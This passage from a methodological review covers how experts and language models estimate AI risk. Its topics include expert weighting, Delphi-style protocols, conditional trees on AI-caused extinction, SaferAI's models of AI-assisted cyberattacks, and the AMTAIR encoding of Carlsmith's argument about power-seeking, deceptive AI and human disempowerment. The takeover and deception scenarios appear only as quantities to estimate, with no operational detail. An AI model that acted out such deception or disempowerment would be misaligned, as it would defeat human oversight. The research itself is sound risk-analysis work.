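| Emil | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| Farah | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

If Emil's information score is twice Dana's, he gets about a fifth of the weight and Dana gets nearly all the rest. Farah gets almost none, however narrow her ranges are.

*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. When Colson and Cooke used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which is an easy test, performance weights did better in all but one study. When they set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and judged the result on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Equal weights were better calibrated on the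 questions held back, so the advantage of performance weights came from their narrower ranges.

So the evidence favours performance weights for people who value precision, but is less clear for those who mainly fear overconfidence. Ten questions are also a short test, so one lucky expert can end up with most of the weight. For AI risk, the bigger difficulty is finding suitable calibration questions. Analysts could easily ask about next year's benchmark scores or chip prices, but skill at predicting those may have little to do with judging whether humanity will lose control of AI by 2070, where nobody has a track record.

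### Discussion with and without consensus

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, relies on discussion and doesn't score the experts. A facilitator gives the experts the same file of evidence. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median and usually the quartiles, which mark the middle half of the distribution. The facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves, and the experts explain their differences. The group then agrees on one distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Before finishing, the facilitator tells the group what the curve implies, such as a 10 per cent chance of a value above some level, so that they can correct it.

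Asking a group to agree on one probability curve brings out the reasons behind the numbers, but the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and a confident speaker may sway the group. The agreed curve may also not match any participant's own opinion, so an encoder shouldn't attribute it to any of them.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) collects estimates from experts without requiring them to agree. (It is unrelated to the language-model method of the same name.) Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them privately, and the analysts combine the revised answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between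 the lowest and highest.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop in which researchers at SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, tried the protocol. They invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI, of whom seven answered every question. For each of five questions, participants had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The researchers excluded two people's answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both had misread the question, a mistake that five minutes of discussion was evidently too short to catch.

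### Asking how claims are related

These protocols were designed mainly for one quantity at a time. *Expert Judgement for Dependence in Probabilistic Modelling* (Werner et al., 2017) reviewed ways of asking experts how uncertain quantities are related. The review found extensive guidance for single quantities but very little for dependence between them.

For yes-or-no claims, an interviewer can ask for conditional probabilities: "Suppose there are no strong incentives to build these systems. How likely is it that aligning them is much harder?" Each answer fills one row of a probability table, so the number of questions grows quickly as conditions are added.

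For quantities such as dates, analysts often want a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the order of one set of values follows the order of another. Few people have a feel for such a number, so the interviewer can ask an easier question and convert the answer. In the race between catastrophe and alignment, for example, the question might be: "Suppose alignment arrives later than your median date. How likely is it that catastrophe also comes later than your median date for that?" An answer of 50 per cent means that the dates are unrelated. If *q* is the answer and the dependence follows a Gaussian copula, the correlation is

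ρ = sin(π(*q* − 0.5))

An answer of 80 per cent gives a correlation of 0.81, and the rank correlation is almost the same. A correlation of about that size noticeably raised the risk in the earlier calculation, so the question is worth asking.

An expert's answers to separate questions may contradict each other. If the expert gives a correlation of 0.9 between A and B and 0.9 between B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. An expert who considers each pair on its own can easily give a lower number.

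People's conditional probabilities can also be inconsistent with their overall figure. If a warning sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing, and the risk would be 10 per cent if it did, the overall risk can't be below 2 per cent. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that even superforecasters often broke this rule at first. The survey checked each answer and asked for a revision if it was inconsistent.

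### Groups that build a network

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) collects the structure of a network as well as its numbers. Delphi is an older method in which experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Nicholson and colleagues developed BARD for analysts with no experience of Bayesian networks, with funding from a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants work through six steps, in which they explore the problem, build the parts of the network (three steps), test it on specific scenarios, and write a report.

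Each person works privately and can see others' work only after publishing their own. This preserves the variety of ideas that a group might lose if everyone started from the first proposal. Contributions are anonymous, and a facilitator can guide the discussion. Participants can go back to earlier steps and add a few variables at a time. The software displays probabilities as numbers or words and drafts parts of the report, such as the part on which evidence matters most.

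In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), 25 teams of six to nine people used BARD on three reasoning problems, while 58 people worked alone with ordinary office software. On each problem, the teams' average score was 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations above the individuals'. The difference is very large, but the teams had both the software and one another, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. In an earlier experiment, people working alone with a version of BARD outperformed a control group by 0.8 standard deviations, which suggests that building networks helps by itself.

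These problems had correct answers, as Sam's does once someone supplies the missing figure. The results are therefore good evidence that BARD helps people reason from the information they have. They are much weaker evidence that a group using BARD would choose the right variables for an argument about AI, where nobody can check the answer.

### Choosing events with conditional trees

Experts can also suggest which events belong in a model. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach to build conditional trees, which are simplified Bayesian networks that lead from earlier events to one final question. Here the question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

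Interviewees first gave a probability for extinction. They then suggested events that they thought were at least 10 per cent likely by an early date, often 2030, and that would greatly increase their estimate. They picked the best one, described it in more detail, and gave the probability of extinction if it happened. The interviewers usually repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming that the earlier events had occurred. They didn't ask how likely each chosen event was, and later wrote that they should have.

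Other people turned the suggestions into 75 questions that could eventually be settled, and this sometimes changed what the suggestions meant. One expert had suggested the arrival of an AI that fits Carlsmith's definition of APS systems. The final question was whether, by 2030, Carlsmith would say he was at least 90 per cent confident that one exists. This is easier to settle, but the answer depends partly on Carlsmith's opinion, which could differ from the facts.

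The next task was to measure how informative each question was. The value of a question is how much its answer would be expected to change a person's estimate of the final risk. Suppose *c* is the event in the question and *U* is extinction. The formula is

value = P(*c*) × KL(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × KL(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

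KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

Someone who puts the risk near zero has little uncertainty to remove. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide a question's value by the maximum possible for that person, which is the value of learning for certain whether *U* will happen. The first row below uses one superforecaster's real answers about a scenario in which AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, and the second row is invented.

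| Chance of the event | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.05% | 25% |
| 35% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 3% |

A very unlikely event can therefore score highly on this measure if it would change someone's mind dramatically. The eight superforecasters gave this question an average score of 3.55 per cent, the highest for any question about 2030, but this one person accounts for most of it. The other seven averaged about 0.5 per cent.

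McCaslin and colleagues report that their questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For later dates, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper's rounded averages give a ratio of about ten for 2030, which falls to between six and seven without the superforecaster's extreme answer, so the advantage doesn't depend on that answer alone.

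The comparison is still biased towards the interview method, because its questions had to pass a screening round in which the same eight superforecasters were among the judges, while the researchers chose the rival questions mainly for popularity. The result shows that a deliberate search can find more informative questions than selecting by popularity does, but not that a typical interview question is nine times better.

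The most informative question also depended on the respondents. For a small group of experts worried about AI, it was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070, which scored 14.7 per cent of the maximum. The same question scored only 0.4 per cent among superforecasters, and on average a "yes" made them slightly less worried. They may have taken "yes" to mean that there would probably be no AGI at all, whereas the experts may have pictured a misaligned AGI. An encoder could avoid this ambiguity by asking separately whether AGI exists and whether it is aligned.

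Scores for individual questions don't provide a complete tree, because the events may depend on one another. Superforecasters therefore also considered all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. By then, two of the seven participants had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the overall risk, raising the group's average from 0.25 to 0.94 per cent, so combining the new figures with the old scores would mix two different sets of beliefs. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the final question and four of the indicators, along with pairs that combine them.

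### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI used elicitation to build much larger models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The method, described by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, starts with published lists of attackers, targets and types of attack. These give 560 possible combinations, which the team narrowed down using historical cases, plausibility and the ways in which AI might help. Four cybersecurity experts helped them arrive at nine scenarios. For each one, the model estimates annual harm:

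annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team splits the chance that an attack succeeds into steps that an expert can estimate. Smaller steps are easier to match with evidence, but the team warns against dividing too far. An expert asked whether the whole attack would succeed can allow for routes the modeller missed. If experts are asked about narrow steps instead, each may imagine a different route, so that their combined answers describe an attack none of them had in mind.

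The first set of estimates assumes that attackers make little or no use of AI. These estimates come from historical data and incident reports, and an expert reviews them. To check one reviewer, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test is clever and other modellers could copy it, but it involved only one person and couldn't show whether the other nine probabilities were right.

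To estimate what AI adds, the experts look at tasks from a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems. For each task, they suppose it is the hardest one an AI system can solve more than nine times out of ten, and then estimate each part of the risk. About five tasks of increasing difficulty are enough to draw a rough curve. The estimates fill a conditional probability table in which the parent is the AI's ability, so the team can update the risk model when a new AI system is tested on the benchmark.

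In the earlier pilot, Murray and colleagues told experts that one step of an attack had a 25 per cent chance of success without AI. The experts' estimates rose to 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks, though they disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues also told them to assume that the attacker could make full use of the AI model, so calculating the overall chance of success would require a separate estimate of how likely that is.

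A Bayesian network combines the answers, treating some steps as ones that must all succeed and others as alternatives. The program draws values from the experts' distributions thousands of times, taking all the values in each run from the same expert. This keeps one person's optimistic or pessimistic answers together, which the simulations based on answers from Carlsmith's reviewers and Bates's respondents did not do.

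The network still omits some dependencies. More people would probably attempt an attack that is likely to work, but the model doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, an omission Murray and colleagues acknowledge. If the two rise together, omitting the link makes the estimate of expected harm too low, just as averaging within steps did for Ana and Boris. Murray and colleagues also leave out the usual allowance for unknown routes to success, and they expect the model to understate the risk from rare, extremely damaging attacks.

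### Simulated experts

A single SaferAI model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team also used a language model to simulate the experts. The team gave it five profiles of cybersecurity professionals with different backgrounds and priorities. For each profile, the language model analysed the benchmark task, set a plausible range, checked for overconfidence and then gave an estimate. The team averaged the five estimates.

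Nine human experts completed two rounds of estimates for one of the nine scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared their answers with those of the simulated experts:

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | The simulated experts were close to the humans |
| Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | They disagreed more, and the simulated experts often expected AI to add much less |
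| Total risk | The simulated experts gave lower figures, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder |
| Uncertainty | The simulated experts were more certain, especially about very capable AI |

The close match between simulated and human experts on probabilities is encouraging, but the total also depends on the quantities they disagreed about. The human experts also disagreed most with each other about those quantities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1 but a number of attackers can. The simulated experts' lower uncertainty is harder to trust, because five profiles simulated by one language model share its training and probably many of its mistakes. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between five people.

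The team's other checks mostly test consistency. For example, the simulated experts' estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when they used two benchmarks that measure similar abilities. This suggests the method is repeatable but doesn't show that it is accurate. In another test, the simulated estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups, but it is unclear what to conclude from the other group.

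Human stand-ins have also had mixed success. For the conditional trees, McCaslin et al. asked five colleagues who knew the worried experts well to predict which questions those experts would find informative. The colleagues' rankings were moderately good for the later dates, but for 2030, the questions they ranked higher tended to be ones the experts ranked lower. The experts also gave second place to a question that had been picked at random from the bottom half of the list.

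All nine scenarios have simulated estimates, but only one has a full set of human estimates for comparison. One human expert checked the simulated figures for what AI adds for implausible values. Murray and colleagues found that AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine, but they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

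## Extraction by language models

SaferAI's simulated experts answered questions about a model that people had already built. A language model can also build such a model, by reading an essay and returning variables, links and probabilities. This takes minutes, so a program could encode a whole literature, which no human team would have time to do. The main risk is that a language model will readily supply a plausible number even when the author gave none.

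### From prose to a network in AMTAIR

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system that automates the kind of work the MTAIR team did by hand. His master's thesis prints the prompts and much of the code in the chapter *AMTAIR*, so readers can check where the numbers come from. The system works roughly like this:

1. A program cleans up the document and picks out the parts that contain arguments.
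2. A language model (GPT-4 or Claude) lists the variables and arranges them by cause and effect, in a version of ArgDown.
3. Ordinary code reads this structure and writes out the probability questions it raises.
4. A language model answers the questions. The result is a BayesDown file, which is the same structure with numbers added.
5. Ordinary code turns the file into a Bayesian network and draws it as an interactive diagram.

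Here is a short invented paragraph to encode:

> Rival laboratories will probably release new models every few months. This pressure tends to shorten safety testing, and a serious accident is more likely when testing is short.

In AMTAIR's format, its structure could look like this:

```
[Serious_Accident]: A deployed model causes serious harm. {"instantiations": ["serious_accident_TRUE", "serious_accident_FALSE"]}
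  + [Short_Testing]: The laboratory shortens its safety tests. {"instantiations": ["short_testing_TRUE", "short_testing_FALSE"]}
    + [Fast_Rivals]: Rivals release new models every few months. {"instantiations": ["fast_rivals_TRUE", "fast_rivals_FALSE"]}
```

The "instantiations" are the values a variable can take. In ordinary ArgDown, an indented line with a plus sign supports the statement above it. AMTAIR uses the same layout for causes, so the network's arrows run from the more indented line to the less indented one. This avoids the mistake of copying an argument map's arrows into a network, as long as the language model lists causes rather than reasons.

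The code would then generate 14 questions, although this network needs only five numbers. Seven of the questions ask for the probability that something is false, which follows from the probability that it is true. Two more ask for overall probabilities that can be calculated from the tables. A language model's answers to all 14 can therefore be inconsistent with each other.

The finished entry for the accident might be:

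```
[Serious_Accident]: A deployed model causes serious harm. {
  "instantiations": ["serious_accident_TRUE", "serious_accident_FALSE"],
  "priors": {"p(serious_accident_TRUE)": "0.143", "p(serious_accident_FALSE)": "0.857"},
  "posteriors": {
    "p(serious_accident_TRUE|short_testing_TRUE)": "0.20",
    "p(serious_accident_TRUE|short_testing_FALSE)": "0.05",
    "p(serious_accident_FALSE|short_testing_TRUE)": "0.80",
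    "p(serious_accident_FALSE|short_testing_FALSE)": "0.95"
  }
}
```

The labels are slightly confusing. "Priors" here are marginal probabilities, and "posteriors" are the rows of the conditional probability table. The paragraph supports the five necessary numbers to very different degrees:

| Probability | Value in the example | What the paragraph offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals release models quickly | 0.80 | "probably" |
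| Testing is short, if they do | 0.70 | "tends to" |
| Testing is short, if they don't | 0.30 | only that it is lower than the figure above |
| Serious accident, if testing is short | 0.20 | only that it is higher than the figure below |
| Serious accident, if it isn't | 0.05 | only that it is lower than the figure above |

These values give a 14 per cent chance of a serious accident. Replacing the last two with 0.02 and 0.01 gives 1.6 per cent, and those values fit the paragraph equally well.

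### Carlsmith's argument with 23 variables

Meyer also applied the system to Carlsmith's report. The resulting network has 23 variables, 29 links and six levels of causes, and the code generated more than 100 probability questions for it. Meyer estimates that an expert might need days to do by hand what AMTAIR did in minutes.

Carlsmith's argument has only six premises, but his report discusses much more, so a larger network can still be faithful to the report. Such a network can show, for example, that both incentives and deception affect whether developers deploy a misaligned system. But it also contains many more claims to check. Of the 253 pairs among 23 variables, 224 have no direct link, which implies independence assumptions that Carlsmith may not share.

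The extra variables also need numbers he never gave. The table for deployment has these four rows:

| Incentives to build | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| strong | yes | 0.90 |
| strong | no | 0.75 |
| weak | yes | 0.60 |
| weak | no | 0.30 |

The order of these figures is sensible, but none of them is among the probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises.

### A prompt without the source text

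AMTAIR uses separate prompts for the structure and the probabilities. The structure prompt instructs the language model to reveal the author's own causal model, to keep the author's terms where possible, and not to evaluate or improve the argument.

The probability prompt, by contrast, addresses the language model as an expert in probabilistic reasoning and tells it to "estimate" the probabilities. The printed template has slots for the questions and the ArgDown structure, but not for the source text. The prompt also calls for a complete set of probabilities and doesn't mention that the author may have left some out.

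In the invented example, the language model would therefore estimate how quickly rivals release models without the word "probably" in its input. The structure prompt includes an instruction to notice how certain the author is, but the format has no field for recording this. Even an explicit "90 per cent" would reach the next step only if the model copied it into a variable's description.

As printed, this step elicits probabilities from a language model rather than extracting them from the text. Yet the Carlsmith network contains some of his figures, such as the 95 per cent chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. *AMTAIR* reports that the language model used Carlsmith's estimates where they were available and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. The model may have had access to the text in some way that the template doesn't show, or it may have reproduced the figures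 from its training data. Running the system on a copy of the report with altered probabilities would help to settle this, because if it still returned the original 95 per cent, that figure would have come from the training data.

The bigger problem is that the BayesDown file doesn't mark which numbers are Carlsmith's. In a policy example, Meyer attributes to "Carlsmith's original model" a 70 per cent chance that developers deploy a misaligned system, although Carlsmith's six premises include no such figure. Meyer then estimates that mandatory safety certification could lower existential risk from about 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A reader could easily think this estimate follows from Carlsmith's beliefs, but it depends partly on numbers from a language model.

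### Filling the tables from a model's own knowledge

Estimates from a language model may still be useful if their source is clear. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested how good such estimates are in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They took 80 published Bayesian networks from fields such as medicine and engineering, removed the probabilities, and asked language models to fill them in, given the structure and a short description of each variable. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far each completed network was from the published one.

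They compared two ways of asking for the probabilities in a row of a table. The first is to request them all at once. The second is to ask about each possible value separately and then scale the answers so that they add up to 1. For example, if a model gives 0.6 for "true" and 0.2 for "false", the scaled values are 0.75 and 0.25.

The simplest serious baseline was a uniform table, which gives every value the same probability. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all did better than it with both ways of asking, though the evidence for DeepSeek-V3 was weak. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the ordinary models from the same companies. Random tables and estimates that the models made without descriptions of the variables both did worse than uniform tables. The worst method used the probabilities that a language model assigns internally to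 words such as "true", rather than the numbers it writes.

Asking about each value separately worked better than requesting a whole row at once for seven of the eight models. On another measure that counts every row of every table equally, requesting a whole row at once was worse than a uniform table for most models. These results suggest that AMTAIR's estimates may be less accurate because it puts more than 100 questions in a single prompt.

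The estimates were most useful in combination with data. Nafar and colleagues treat a language model's estimate as if it were a number of extra observations:

*p* = (α*q* + *c*) / (α + *n*)

*q* is the language model's probability, *c* is the number of times the event happened in *n* observed cases, and α is the weight given to *q*, expressed as a number of cases. Suppose *q* is 70 per cent and the event happened in four of ten cases. If α is 5, the combined probability is (5 × 0.7 + 4) / (5 + 10), or 50 per cent.

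They also used networks to classify cases in nine datasets, with tables from GPT-4o, from data or from both. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, on which random guessing got 0.50:

| Source of the probabilities | Graph learned from the data | Simple fixed graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Ten cases alone | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Ten cases and GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.72 |
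| All the training data alone | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All the training data and GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o's estimates helped noticeably when there were only ten cases. With all the data, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Some bad failures don't show up in the averages. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, GPT-4o's tables scored 0.24 with the learned graph, less than half of what random guessing achieved.

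These results may not apply to AI risk, for several reasons. There are no cases of AI takeover to combine with the estimates. Most models did poorly on networks from the social sciences, which are probably closer to AI risk than engineering is. The published networks may also have been in the models' training data. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might give better or worse estimates.

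Even perfect results in this experiment would not be evidence that language models can extract an argument faithfully. The models had no author's argument to read, and they were scored on how well they matched the published tables. Nafar and colleagues also told them to give their best guess, whereas a faithful extractor has to leave some values blank.

Language models can also propose the links from their own knowledge. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can do this without any data. A graph made this way may be right about which things affect each other, but it can't show what a particular author believes.

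### Causal graphs from long papers

A proper test of extraction needs a long text and a graph by the same author. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers that each centre on one causal diagram. They removed the diagram and direct references to it, then asked language models to reconstruct it from the remaining text. The texts average about 40,000 characters. The diagrams average 25 variables and 37 links, which makes them similar in size to AMTAIR's Carlsmith network.

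The benchmark, called ReCITE, counts a link as valid if either the author's diagram or the text supports it. It also measures how much of the diagram the model recovered, giving more weight to the most important parts. Here are five of the ten models tested:

| Model | Share of variables recovered | Share of links recovered | Validity of the links it drew | Overall score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
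| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.853 | 0.535 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.524 | 0.309 | 0.804 | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.527 | 0.281 | 0.865 | 0.501 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.504 | 0.231 | 0.773 | 0.460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.341 | 0.111 | 0.615 | 0.295 |

The best models rarely invented links, but they recovered less than a third of the author's. A reader who checked only the extracted links might therefore conclude that the extraction had gone well. The models did poorly even when they were given the variables, so finding the links seems to be the main difficulty.

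These scores probably understate how well the models read. About 12 per cent of the variables in the diagrams never appear in the text, so even a perfect reader would have to guess them. The authors presumably also drew some links from knowledge that they didn't write down. But Saklad and colleagues helped the models by telling them how many variables to find, which AMTAIR's prompt doesn't do. Another language model did the scoring, though four candidate judges ranked the outputs similarly.

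ReCITE's published results stop at Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their developers have since released newer models, which may score higher than 0.535.

Benchmarks for arguments mostly use shorter texts or easier tasks. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) compares models up to GPT-5.2 on two datasets and finds that the GPT family did best. Classification only requires a model to decide, for instance, whether one statement supports another, attacks it or does neither. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) goes further by using language models to link the claims and premises in student essays. The language models outperformed older models trained specifically for the task, on a score that counts rare types of link as heavily as common ones.

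In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) present a system that attempts the whole task, from plain text to a graph with support, attacks and undercutting attacks. They describe its performance on benchmarks as reasonable. The output is an argument map, so encoding it as a Bayesian network would still require choosing the direction of the arrows.

### Counting incidents in the news

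Another way to avoid invented probabilities is to count reported incidents. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) builds a model from news reports of AI incidents in an archive run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. A person and a program first remove duplicate reports. A language model then labels each report using a fixed vocabulary for details such as the AI system involved, its purpose, the hazard and the people at risk, and briefly explains each choice. A person checks the labels, and a program counts them and writes the results in ProbLog, a programming language for facts and rules with probabilities.

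To choose a language model, the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and compared three small models that run on a laptop. They picked gemma3 for its precision and explanations. They suggest testing much larger models.

The model's output for facial recognition illustrates what the probabilities mean:

| Risk level under the EU's AI Act | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 0.333 |
| High | 0.167 |
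| Limited | 0.167 |
| Minimal | 0.333 |

The four figures are shares of the labels that facial recognition received in the news sample. They don't measure the chance that a facial recognition system will cause harm, which would require knowing how many systems are in use without making the news. All are multiples of one sixth, so they could come from as few as six reports. One rule in the model issues a warning when the "unacceptable" share is at least 30 per cent. With six reports, removing one of the two "unacceptable" ones would lower that share to 20 per cent and cancel the warning.

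The formula for links between hazards is labelled as the probability of the source given the target, but it divides by the number of reports that mention the source, so it gives the probability of the target given the source. These can differ widely. If 50 reports mention poor training, ten mention discrimination and eight mention both, the probability of discrimination given poor training is 16 per cent, while the probability of poor training given discrimination is 80 per cent.

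Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that a biased or insufficient set of reports would distort the model. Their method also can't encode an argument about events that haven't happened yet. But people can trace the model's probabilities to particular reports and to the reasons for each label, which they can't do with AMTAIR's file.

### Common errors

*AMTAIR* lists the mistakes that Meyer expects from automatic extraction, but he didn't measure how often they occur. He sets a target of 70 to 80 per cent structural accuracy, which he suggests would make the system useful.

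**Unstated premises.** Saklad and colleagues found that the models performed substantially worse as the causal information in a text became less explicit. A language model can try to fill in the missing steps. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) ask models to infer the causes that lie between two events in a text. They check the results against 1,560 scientifically validated cause-effect pairs, which shows whether a step is true but not whether the writer had it in mind.

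A language model may drop the condition attached to a forecast when it extracts a probability. Suppose an author writes that developers are unlikely to align advanced AI without a scientific breakthrough. The model might record a 20 per cent chance of alignment, although that figure applies only if there is no breakthrough. If the author thinks a breakthrough is 50 per cent likely and would raise the chance to 70 per cent, the marginal probability of alignment should be 45 per cent.

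Meyer's own illustration contains an error of this type. The passage he uses says that power-seeking AI poses existential risks "without solved alignment". The extracted graph runs from the development of AGI through rapid self-improvement and power-seeking to existential risk. It has no variable for alignment, so solving alignment would not change the network's probability of existential risk.

A language model can misread pronouns and other references. For example, an author may describe two training methods and then write that "this approach" fails when the judges are biased. If the model picks the wrong method, it attaches the author's claim to the wrong variable. The mistake is hard to spot in the finished graph because every word in the graph comes from the text.

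A language model can return different variables or probabilities for the same text, even with its temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. AMTAIR's structure prompt suggests comparing repeated extractions, since the author was probably clear where they agree and the text may be ambiguous where they differ. This is a sensible way to find passages to reread, but the runs can also agree because the model repeats the same mistake.

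### Checking the output

Many systems ask another language model to review the extracted graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested how well this works. They took 112 short texts with human-drawn graphs and introduced defects into the graphs one at a time, such as a missing field, a link to a statement that doesn't exist, or a cycle. They had Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model than those in ReCITE's results, review each graph three times.

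The reviewer caught nearly all the defects, including 97 per cent of the cycles. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6 per cent of the correct graphs it gave different verdicts on identical requests. False alarms matter most when few graphs have defects. If 50 of 1,000 graphs had defects, the reviewer would flag about 49 of those and about 93 correct ones, so roughly two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

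Ordinary code can find every one of these defects without false alarms, in about a millisecond instead of nearly three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend running exact checks first, including one that confirms each statement's text occurs in the source. They would use language models only for what code can't check, such as whether the graph fits the meaning of the text. Their graphs had at most ten nodes, so a reviewer might miss more defects in one as large as Carlsmith's.

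There is less evidence for other remedies. *From Argument Components to Graphs* found that having language models debate a link helped only when the original prediction was uncertain. When the model was already confident, debate introduced doubt without improving accuracy. In *From Prototype to Platform*, Meyer plans to train models specifically for extraction, flag ambiguous passages for human review and keep an audit trail, all reasonable ideas that he hasn't tested.

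A simpler fix for AMTAIR's probability step is to give the language model the source text and let it answer "not stated". The format could also require a label for each number, chosen from a fixed list such as "stated", "derived", "estimated" and "missing". Bąba and Chudziak's results suggest that a fixed list would help. When they asked a language model to generate graphs, it never entered an invalid value in fields with a list of permitted values, but it did so in 24 of the 112 graphs in a field without one.

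A language model could give its own guess the valid but incorrect label "stated". To catch such errors, the format could require an exact quotation for every number labelled "stated", and ordinary code could check that the quotation occurs in the source and contains the number. A person would still have to check that the quotation is about the right claim and includes the claim's conditions.

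## Testing whether the model says what the author said

Even when every number has a quotation behind it, a model can still misrepresent its author. An encoder can test for this in several ways, and each test misses something:

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the probabilities | Numbers that contradict each other | A consistent model of the wrong argument |
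| Trace each variable, link and number to a passage | Invented claims and dropped conditions | Parts of the argument that the model leaves out |
| Compare independent encodings | One encoder's personal choices | Mistakes that all the encoders share |
| Translate the model back into prose | Strange implications of the graph and tables | Errors that the translator silently repairs |
| Ask the author | Misreadings of an ambiguous sentence | Changes of mind since the author wrote the text |

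AMTAIR is a good system to try them on, because Meyer's thesis prints so much of its output.

### Recalculating the probabilities

Because AMTAIR's files store marginal probabilities that also follow from the tables, contradictions are easy to find. *AMTAIR* prints these values for part of the Carlsmith network:

| Entry | Printed value |
|---|---|
| AI disempowers humanity | 0.208 |
| Existential catastrophe, if it does | 0.95 |
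| Existential catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.05 |

The first three values imply that the last should be 0.208 × 0.95, or 0.198. The excerpt therefore gives two different probabilities of catastrophe, 5 per cent and 20 per cent.

The mistake is probably in the 0.208, which is the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for his first three premises. Disempowerment also requires his next two, which lower the figure to 0.054, and multiplying that by 0.95 gives the expected 5 per cent. The 0.208 seems to be a correct number attached to the wrong claim, and anyone who quoted it would nearly quadruple Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment. A simpler example of the file format in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* has the same problem, with a stated risk of 0.05 and an implied risk of 0.19.

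The garden example contains a different error. The tables for rain, the sprinkler and wet grass imply that the sprinkler runs with probability 0.322 and the grass is wet with probability 0.453. *AMTAIR* prints 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass, so the two values appear to be swapped. The 0.448 is also slightly too low for wet grass. It would be right if grass never got wet without rain or the sprinkler, but the table gives wet grass a 1 per cent chance when there is neither. Somebody probably changed that entry after calculating the marginal.

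The chapter describes this example as coherent because every distribution adds up to 1 and no table has gaps. Swapped values still pass that check, so a program needs to recalculate each marginal from the tables to catch them. These errors carry over into the diagram users see, because AMTAIR's code sets each variable's label and colour from the stored marginal.

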